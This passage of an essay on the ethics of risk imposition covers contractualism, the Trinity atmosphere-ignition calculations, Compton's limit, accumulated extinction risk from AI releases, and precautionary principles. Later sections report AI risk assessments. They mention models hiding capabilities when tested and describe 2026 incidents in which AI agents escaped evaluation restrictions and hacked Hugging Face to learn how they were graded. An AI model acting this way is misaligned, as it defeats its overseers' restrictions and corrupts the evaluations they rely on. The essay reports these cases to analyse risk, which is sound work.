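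Thomson and McCarthy also disagree about luck. Thomson imagines a man who flips his light switch and, through unforeseeable coincidences, burns his neighbour. She holds that he infringed the neighbour's claim, although he was not at fault. McCarthy thinks that whether an act is permissible depends on its expected consequences, not its actual ones. His view fits a charge of recklessness better, since that charge concerns a choice people made on the evidence they had.

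McCarthy thinks luck still matters for compensation. In his view, people who impose risks should usually compensate those they harm and pay the others nothing, because a guarantee of full compensation leaves nobody worse off. He calls it a "truly delightful feature" of this rule that it can be applied without knowing the probability of harm. But the rule does require identifying the victims, which is impossible for two of Hansson's three chemicals. Death is an even harder case, since money cannot make a dead person as well off as before.

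### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed that people would agree to pool the ordinary risks of life, each accepting some danger from others in return for the freedom to impose similar danger on them. Nozick objects that the pool is unfair to a child who dies in an accident before growing old enough to benefit from it.

Sven Ove Hansson develops the idea of exchange to solve the paralysis problem. He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, and that this right is overridden only when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving can meet this condition. Traffic endangers a pedestrian, but it also gives her buses, deliveries and ambulances, and she may drive if she wants to. If the traffic laws are fair, she is probably better off than she would be in a town without vehicles.

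The man who pours his chemical into the river fails the test, because he saves money for himself and offers the people downstream nothing. The roulette player also fails, even if his gun has a million chambers. Hansson can therefore condemn both without setting a threshold. Unlike an expected-value theorist, he would also condemn a factory that endangered its neighbours purely for the benefit of people elsewhere, however large the benefit.

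The main difficulty is deciding how large a system to consider. If a factory owner could justify a risk by saying that industry as a whole has made nearly everyone richer, almost any risk would be acceptable. But if every act has to benefit each person it endangers, an ambulance may not speed past someone who will never need one. The sensible choice is somewhere in between, perhaps a practice that people could regulate or stop separately from other practices. A laboratory then could not justify a dangerous experiment on viruses by citing the benefits of medicine in general if medicine could do without the experiment.

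Restrictions can also be unfair. Nozick gives the example of a person with epilepsy who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If other people forbid him to drive to protect themselves, Nozick thinks they should compensate him for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. But he thinks they need not compensate a manufacturer for banning an efficient but very dangerous process, because the manufacturer can still earn a living in ordinary ways. By this reasoning, a technology company forced to give up its most profitable project has not suffered the kind of disadvantage that calls for compensation.

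### Contractualism before and after the event

Contractualism, whose best-known version is T. M. Scanlon's, is the view that an act is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject the principle allowing it. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time, without adding them together, so a million headaches cannot outweigh one death. But when an act is risky, they must decide whether to compare complaints before anyone knows who will suffer or afterwards.

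Before the event (*ex ante*), each person has a complaint about their own prospects, which is weaker if the harm is less likely to happen to them. After the event (*ex post*), whoever suffers the harm has a complaint about the full harm. People can take this complaint into account in advance if they can foresee that somebody will have it, even if they do not know who.

The difference is clear if one compares the river, where a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, with the method of disposal that is certain to kill one person. Judged before the event, the river is much better, because the person certain to die has a complaint a million times stronger than that of anyone by the river. The two options are much closer when judged after the event. If the risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance (1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000) that at least one person by the river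 dies, and that person loses as much as the other victim would have.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the *ex ante* view with an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine will save every child but leave them all with a permanent limp. Another gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. A parent who cared only about their own child might well choose the second vaccine, and Frick thinks it is permissible to give it to everyone, although about a thousand children will probably die. An *ex post* contractualist compares one child's death with another child's limp, so has to choose the first vaccine.

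Frick would judge differently if doctors knew in advance which thousand children the second vaccine would fail to protect. Those children would have no chance of benefiting from it, so they could reasonably object. Frick's verdict therefore depends on what the doctors know. Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* discusses a case that the philosopher Michael Otsuka uses to criticise this dependence. Officials have to release a hazard over either Florida or California. In Florida, a man named Bob Johnson will lose his leg. In California, forty million people will face a tiny risk of death, and the officials know that someone there will die. On the *ex ante* view, they should release it over California, because losing a leg for certain is worse than a tiny risk of death. Otsuka objects that this sacrifices someone's life to save a leg, merely because nobody knows whose life it is.

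Otsuka's objection is strong, but the *ex post* view brings back the serious problem of paralysis. If people fly for long enough, a falling aircraft will eventually kill someone on the ground. That person's death is a much greater loss than the inconvenience to any one traveller of not flying, so it seems that nobody may fly. Scanlon responded that people may go ahead if they take reasonable precautions. This is sensible, but it is hard to say which precautions are reasonable without considering how many people benefit.

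Another objection to the *ex ante* view, made in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, is that it cannot explain why the victims of a useful but risky practice should receive reasonable compensation. If the risk was acceptable to them beforehand, they seem to have no complaint once they are harmed. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, concludes that *ex ante* contractualism may not supply a whole ethics of risk but does identify considerations that any such ethics must include. That seems right, because a person's own prospects matter, but so does the fact that somebody is going to die.

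### Is an unrealised risk a harm?

John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, argues that risk is sometimes itself a kind of harm, which would make it easy to explain why the lucky taxi driver wronged his passengers. He starts from the idea that people need enough acceptable options to plan their own lives. Someone who lays traps on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps on one. Oberdiek thinks imposing a risk can narrow a person's safe options in the same way, and so set back her interests without injuring or frightening her.

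A 2013 review of Oberdiek's earlier work, in the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell, objects that to say risk "limits" options is "to speak metaphorically twice over". Suppose a woman walks down the path without setting off any of the traps or ever learning about them. She did what she wanted, and it is hard to say which option she lost. The same is true of Thomson's roulette victim. Thomson accepts that people often prefer a small but certain harm to a small chance of a great one, but she denies that this makes the chance itself a harm.

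Oberdiek defines risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use, which raises a further problem. Rowe argues in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm* that risks of this kind do not harm people. If every trap on the path is broken but nobody could have known that, a reasonable person would call the path dangerous. But the path was safe all along, so the traps did not remove a safe option.

Oberdiek's account is more convincing when people know about the danger. Residents who avoid a contaminated beach have lost something even if none of them would have fallen ill. The objection probably succeeds for unknown dangers. But an act can wrong someone without harming them. Thomson's example is trespass, which infringes a person's claim even if that person never finds out. The taxi driver could similarly wrong his passengers by treating their lives as his to gamble with. Reeves (2015), in *Standard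 Threats*, makes the related proposal that human rights protect people largely against imposed risks and not against harm as such.

### When the harm strikes everyone at once

A polluted river poses an independent risk to each person, so one may die while the rest are unharmed. Some technologies instead pose a shared risk, such as a small chance of a single accident that kills everyone. The following cases each have one expected death but differ in other ways.

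| Case | Risk to each person | Expected deaths | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known person dies | Certain for that person, zero for others | 1 | 100% |
| A million people face independent risks | 1 in a million | 1 | About 63% |
| A million people face one shared risk | 1 in a million | 1 | 1 in a million |

An expected-value theorist who counts only deaths will treat all three cases as equally bad. The shared risk is worse if it could kill all of humanity at once, because that would also end everything people might have passed on. How much worse depends partly on whether one takes an impersonal view, which also counts the lives of people who might never exist.

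For an *ex ante* contractualist, the independent and shared risks are equally bad, since each person has the same prospects in both. The *ex post* view faces a harder problem. Its defenders do not add complaints together, so a million deaths count for no more than one. If they discount a victim's complaint by the chance that there will be any victim, the shared risk looks far better than the independent ones, and an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody on Earth would be easier to justify than a bus service that will probably kill one pedestrian. Letting numbers break ties between equally strong complaints would not help, because the probabilities are so different that the discounted complaints are not equally strong. If they do not discount complaints at all, they have to forbid every activity that could conceivably kill someone.

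McCarthy's right against risk applies to each person whether or not the danger is shared. But his rule about compensation could not be applied after a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to pay or receive payment. Nozick suggested that people could sell the right to compensation for their own deaths in advance, to a company that bought many such rights. After such a catastrophe, the company would collect nothing, because its staff and everyone who owed it money would be dead.

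Smith's view also has unclear implications for shared risks from technologies that nobody fully understands. Igniting the atmosphere in the first nuclear test would not have required any part of the bomb to malfunction. Whether that disaster would have counted as normal depends on what one takes to be the normal behaviour of the atmosphere, which the physicists were trying to establish.

Hansson's test is harder to pass when a risk threatens all of humanity. Drivers endanger each other, but very few people could build a technology that endangers everybody, so most people face the danger without being able to impose anything similar in return. A developer would have to show that the project was still fair to them and worked to the advantage of each of them, including those too old or too poor to benefit much. Oberdiek's concern about safe options also applies most strongly here, because people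 can avoid a contaminated beach but cannot move away from a danger to the whole planet.

These disagreements matter most when the shared risk is very small. If a project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, each person faces a 10% chance of being killed, so even a contractualist who refuses to add complaints together can object on behalf of any one person.

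## How much risk is too much

Almost everyone would call a 10% chance of killing all of humanity too high. Häggström would not object to a driver's manoeuvre, or to the release of an AI model, that had one chance in 10^30 of causing disaster. He notes that crossing a street is probably more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. A risk becomes substantial somewhere between those two figures, but it is hard to say where. Physicists working on the American atomic bomb faced a version of this question in 1942.

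### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

That summer J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, gathered a small group at Berkeley. They discussed whether the heat of an atomic bomb could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and so produce a much larger explosion. Edward Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy heated the nearby air enough for it to react too, the fire might spread around the planet. Hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry. Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

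Hans Bethe led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In a 1991 interview, published by Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said he had worked on the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". He said Teller was soon convinced and had Emil Konopinski do a more thorough calculation. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in report LA-602, which they completed in August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test.

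According to the report, the reaction can spread only if the nuclei in each newly heated region release energy faster than the region loses it. Most of the energy is lost through electrons, which take it from the nuclei and radiate it away, and air is too transparent to trap the radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed, for instance, that nuclei would react whenever they collided and that each reaction would release a great deal of energy. Even with these assumptions, the calculated losses exceeded the gains. The margin narrowed at very high temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to those temperatures.

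The last page of LA-602 qualifies its calculation. The physicists could not rule out a more complicated kind of burning that might sustain itself. They added that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactive contamination. Because of these doubts, the report ends by calling for further work. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July the scientists had been extrapolating further from what they knew. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive for making this comparison, but it suggests that at least one participant thought the evidence before Trinity could have been better.

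### Compton's three in a million

The story that Compton set a numerical limit on the risk comes from the novelist Pearl S. Buck, who interviewed him for a magazine article in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. Some later writers misquote the limit as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, as Horgan does in a note to the Bethe interview.

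In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. LA-602 supports Bethe insofar as it analyzes gains and losses of energy and gives no probability of disaster. But Bethe was not at Buck's interview, and Compton could have had a limit in mind without understanding the physics. The figure is poor evidence of what the physicists calculated, but it may be a fair record of how much risk Compton, a senior administrator, would have accepted. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths.

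The physicist Max Tegmark has since revived Compton's limit for AI. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) reports that he wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. He thinks that if several companies agreed on a percentage, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

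Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking Teller's fear seriously, which other teams might not have done, but criticizes how they checked it. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, so the calculation got less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper does. The scientists also wanted the bomb to work for their country's sake, which gave them a motive to believe it was safe. Ord suggests that the project could have told one group, a "red team", to make the strongest case against going ahead, and asked another to analyse the problem from the beginning. Both measures were compatible with secrecy and would have taken few resources for a project of that size.

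### Expected deaths

Compton's limit is easier to judge as a number of expected deaths. The figures below are for a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people now alive.

| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 3 in a million | 24,000 |
| 2% | 160 million |
| 10% | 800 million |

Häggström calls 8,000 "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on", and an engineer who proposed a bridge that would certainly kill 8,000 people would not be allowed to build it. But road traffic kills more than a million people a year worldwide, or about 8,000 every two or three days, and hardly anybody wants to close the roads. So a risk of one in a million might be worth taking for a technology as useful as motor transport, if only deaths counted.

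But extinction would also prevent any later generations from existing. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. If they all count, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 10 billion lives lost on average, more than the present population. However, *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), a sceptical paper by bioethicists, holds that people who never exist because of an extinction are not wronged by it. Häggström has some sympathy for counting future people but now considers the argument an impractical detour, since the people alive today have enough to lose.

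### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each person should state the highest probability of extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI. He called this number the Faust parameter, after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge, and gave his own as 2%. A 2% risk is more than 6,000 times Compton's supposed limit and, by the arithmetic above, amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

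Aaronson's reason is that many other things threaten to wipe humanity out, and AI might save it from them. If survival is all that matters, a 2% risk is worth taking whenever AI would reduce the risk of extinction from other causes by more than two percentage points. Someone who thinks that humanity is otherwise fairly safe should accept only a much lower risk. Häggström gives no exact limit, but says his is far above one in 10^30 and far below the present risk.

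Aaronson's number was for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to one release at a time, because the risks accumulate. If each release has an independent probability *p* of causing extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 2% per release, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving ten releases. The chance first falls below half at 35 releases, when it is 49.3%. Several companies each release several models a year, so 35 releases would not take long. Keeping the total risk from 35 releases down to 2% would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700 per release.

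The formula assumes that the releases are independent, which they probably are not. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the usual methods of controlling AI are useless, in which case the first model will kill everyone, and a 98% chance that they work perfectly. Then the total risk is 2% however many models companies release, and surviving the first one would show that the rest are safe. The truth is probably somewhere between this case and full independence. Developers learn something about later models from earlier ones, but each new model is more capable than those they have experience with. Even so, the way risk accumulates over releases is a good reason to limit the total risk of a whole development programme, since a developer could otherwise make any total look acceptable by dividing it into enough steps.

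### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Häggström thinks 8,000 expected deaths deserve very serious weight, but he would not condemn a project on that basis alone. The figure comes from multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss, and some decision theorists distrust such products. Blaise Pascal reasoned this way when he argued that even a slight chance of eternal happiness makes it sensible to bet on God. In a modern variant called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens to torture a trillion people by magic if he refuses. The man is almost certain the stranger is lying. But if the man decides purely by multiplying, the stranger can always name enough victims to outweigh his doubts.

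One remedy is to ignore every probability below some cutoff, but many risks below the cutoff can add up to one far above it. Another is to put a ceiling on how bad any outcome can be. Near the ceiling, however, killing a trillion people counts as hardly worse than killing a billion, and it becomes acceptable to endanger the trillion for some minor benefit.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that every remedy has a drawback of this sort. Suppose someone is certain to receive a valuable prize and is offered one ten times better in exchange for a 1% relative cut in the chance of winning. The trade looks attractive, and so does another on the same terms. After 2,000 trades, the prize is unimaginably large, but the chance of getting it is about two in a billion, and most people would rather have kept the original prize. To avoid this result, one must either refuse one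 of the trades, although each looks worthwhile, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

This puzzle has no generally accepted solution, but it matters less for technology than it may seem to. Lottery operators rely on accurate probabilities smaller than one in a million, so a probability isn't suspect just because it is that small. It also matters where the number comes from. The mugger's victim has no evidence for the threat, whereas Teller had identified a physical reaction that might have spread. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how to assess warnings of disaster, adds that the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe are very far from tiny. A person can consistently refuse to pay the mugger and still object to a 2% chance of extinction, just as the taxi passenger objects to a 1% chance of a fatal crash.

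### When the safety argument may be wrong

Very small probabilities have a more practical problem, which is that the people who calculate them make mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they are really giving the chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The actual probability of X is then

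P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first term covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second covers the case in which it is flawed. Suppose the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also only 1 in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, which is a thousand times larger than the reported risk.

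A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and an argument can be seriously flawed without being retracted. Studies of hospital drug charts, where a mistake can kill, found the wrong dose in about 1–2% of administrations. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed more than the other kind, and the bomb exploded with about three times the expected force. The fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Ord observes that the physicists had spent longer on that calculation than on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and by then knew more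 about the reactions involved.

The method was devised with particle colliders in mind. When Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York built its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, some people feared that it would produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. A 1999 safety analysis noted that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time. If those collisions produced dangerous strangelets, some would end up in stars and make them explode, and astronomers would see more explosions than they do. The analysis concluded from this that the risk was below two in a billion per year.

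Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. If an error meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the risk would be about three in a million, which is equal to Compton's limit and 1,500 times the reported figure. The argument did have a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

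Physicists made a stronger case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, which critics feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They first argued that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have filled the universe with charged black holes that did visible damage. If that was wrong too, any black hole that could consume the Earth within the planet's natural lifetime would be of a kind that would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe. Each argument guards against a failure in the ones before it, so the chance that all of them are wrong is much smaller. Michelangelo Mangano, one of these physicists, spoke of a probability below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That may be a fair figure for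 the physics, but the chance that the physicists made a mistake is higher.

Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied. They supposed, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the second term of the formula would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument.

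This is the weakest part of Ord and colleagues' case. Many flawed arguments have true conclusions, so a mistake in a proof that something is safe does not mean it is dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument about strangelets, the estimated upper limit on the risk fell. A physicist might reasonably say that 0.15% is far too high for a disaster that contradicts several well-tested theories at once. But that argument could also be wrong, and Ord and colleagues would want someone to state it and check it.

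They also answer the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. There is no known way a pencil could do so, and no more reason to fear dropping it than holding on to it, so the two tiny risks cancel out. The formula also applies to Bethe's judgment of "simply impossible". If his argument was sound, the risk was exactly zero, so the remaining danger in 1945 came from the chance that it was unsound. Outside reviewers could have reduced that chance.

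### What AI developers say about their own models

Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed makes little difference when the claimed risk is large. It might raise an estimate from 10% to 10.001%. With AI the difficulty is more basic, because developers give their judgements in words and have no calculation to check.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 considered whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" doing so and called for further research, which reminds Häggström of the ending of LA-602. Later that year, the company published a framework for grading models as low, medium, high or critical risk in areas such as cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, with rules about which models it could release based on their grades. Häggström has two main objections to such testing.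 The first is that no finite set of tests can cover all the situations a model will meet after public release. The second is that a model clever enough to recognise a test might hide what it can do, so the results are trustworthy only if one already trusts the model.

Anthropic has published more detailed assessments. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions (those that go against what their developers intended). The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that, ten months later, the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low". It adds that the risk from AI that automates AI research remained "low", but that Anthropic was less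 sure of this because its models had begun to get top marks on its best tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating for misalignment with a chain of claims. It argues, among other things, that the models probably cannot do much in secret, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe in most remaining cases, and that the company has thought of the threats that matter. The reasoning could fail at any of these claims, just as it could at any of the 30 steps in the strangelet argument. Anthropic itself lists several possible failures. For example, models may realise more often than the company believes that they are being tested, and their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger.

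METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and not because they trusted the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After reading material withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but did neither.

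Anthropic gave METR much more access for two assessments published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, which is an improvement on the Manhattan Project, where nobody outside could check anything. But the public still has to take much of the evidence on trust.

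None of this settles whether the risk is substantial, because "low" could mean three in a million or 2%. It is also unclear whether anyone could be more precise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether AI might try to escape human control, and that a model may do well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to pass them. The ratings also cover particular models over a few months, so they do not contradict Häggström's much higher estimate for AI development as a whole.

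### The case for scepticism

Jecker and colleagues think warnings of extinction go beyond the evidence. We have no actuarial tables for AI catastrophe, as we do for asteroid strikes, and no precise theory from which to derive a limit on the risk, as we did for colliders. They also note that many of the loudest warnings come from technology leaders with money at stake, and that alarming headlines draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination.

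The lack of statistics is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but not to assume that the risk is small. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large set of trials to draw on either, and managers still had to decide whether to launch. Companies do have a conflict of interest, but it works in both directions, since they may exaggerate the power of their products to impress investors and also play down the dangers to keep selling them. As for attention, a government can regulate discrimination and extinction risk at the same time, although its staff and money are limited.

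The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually, because people and institutions take decades to reorganise their work around a new tool. This would give society time to notice and correct problems. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They think a very capable AI is dangerous mainly if people connect it to important systems without supervision, which can be avoided with familiar methods such as monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes. If they are right, the 2% risk per release in the accumulation argument is far too high, and the risk may not increase much as models improve.

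Events in 2026 tested this view. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Other agents attacked a software repository. Many AI safety researchers took these incidents as evidence that models are misaligned and will become harder to align. Kapoor and Narayanan seek a middle ground between that position and the cybersecurity community's. The incidents are a problem for anyone who relies on restricted access, since the agents got around the restrictions. But they were not catastrophic, and better security might have stopped them. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed part of their training afterwards to improve safety, and that some researchers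 and industry leaders now want to slow development more generally.

In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) gives a different reason for calm: AI agents are much less reliable than they are capable. He contrasts them with Waymo's driverless taxis, which were trained for more than a decade and at first carried the public only within small, sunny suburbs of Phoenix. An agent that fails unpredictably at long tasks would struggle to take over the world. Skorburg does not expect this protection to last, and worries more about what will happen to human work as people reorganise it to suit AI. METR's reviewers relied on a similar limitation when they judged the risk to be low. A safety argument that depends on what models cannot do has to be made again for each more capable model, and developers are working hard to remove those limits.

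## Precaution when the odds are unknown

Nobody can calculate expected deaths or set a Faust parameter without a probability. Regulators faced this problem long before AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, which officials were slow to restrict because scientists had not yet proved that it caused lung disease. By the time they proved it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

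The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action against a serious danger before anyone has proved that it is real. According to Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), West Germany based its environmental policy on an early version in the 1970s, and variations had appeared in at least fourteen international documents by 2003. Jonas's heuristics of fear is a related philosophical idea that gives priority to the worse forecast.

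### Harm, evidence and response

Most versions of the precautionary principle have the same structure: if a possible harm is bad enough and the evidence for it is good enough, somebody should respond in a certain way. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), treats the harm, the evidence and the response as three blanks that people can fill in differently for different problems.

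| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Causes and effects not fully established | Take precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
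| Seas at Risk conference declaration (published 1995) | A serious enough worst case | A small amount of doubt about safety | Stop the activity |

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration says that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government that does nothing because every available measure costs too much still complies. The Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote in Wisconsin, is stronger. It drops the condition that the damage be serious or irreversible, and it says that people should act, not only that uncertainty is no reason to wait. It also calls for the decision to be open and democratic and to consider the alternatives.

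Suppose scientists have a plausible but unproved argument that a new AI model could escape its developer's control. Under the Rio wording, a government could not use the lack of proof as a reason not to require cheap tests. The Wingspread wording would require the developer to make the case that the model is safe, and the Seas at Risk wording would require the developer to stop for as long as even a small doubt remained.

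### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, thinks that weak versions of the precautionary principle are true but obvious. People buckle their seat belts, for example, without proof that they are about to crash. He grants that the point still sometimes needs to be made, since nearly a fifth of Americans in a 1998 survey agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure there was a problem.

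He objects to strong versions, which he thinks lead "in no direction at all". Nuclear power is one of his examples. A government that closes its reactors for fear of a meltdown may burn more coal instead, and coal smoke kills people and warms the climate. If a possible danger is enough to forbid an activity, the government can neither keep the reactors nor close them. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, points out the same problem with AI. AI has already helped researchers model proteins and develop vaccines, so restricting it could also lead to deaths.

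Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. They dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so the side effects of a new drug trouble them more than the cures they would miss without it. Many also assume that nature is benign. The dangers people notice vary by place. European regulators have been stricter about hormones in beef, and American regulators about mad cow disease.

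These biases do not always favour caution, however. An engineer can picture the benefits of her own invention vividly and barely think about its side effects. Sunstein's criticism is also limited to a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The European Commission's guidelines of 2000, which he calls generally sensible, asked for measures in proportion to the danger and for a comparison of the costs of acting and not acting.

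Sunstein has also defended a more limited kind of precaution. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should secure an "option" by giving something up now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. A company that offers an AI model through its own website before publishing it for anyone to download keeps such an option, because it can still withdraw the model.

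### Gardiner's worst-case rule

When nobody can assign probabilities, people can still compare the worst outcome of each choice. Under the *maximin* rule, they choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated the rule in a 2006 paper that Sunstein (2024) discusses in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would be wise to choose B.

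As a general rule, maximin is far too timid. Given a choice between an option worth either 7 or 6 and another worth either 15 or 5, it favours the 7 or 6, and so gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore borrows some limits from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. People should follow the rule only when

- they have no reliable probabilities,
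- they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and
- the options they reject could have intolerable outcomes.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes threats like that of the mugger who claims magic powers. Sunstein agrees that maximin is quite rational under Rawls's conditions, because a person who takes the risk can lose a great deal and gain almost nothing.

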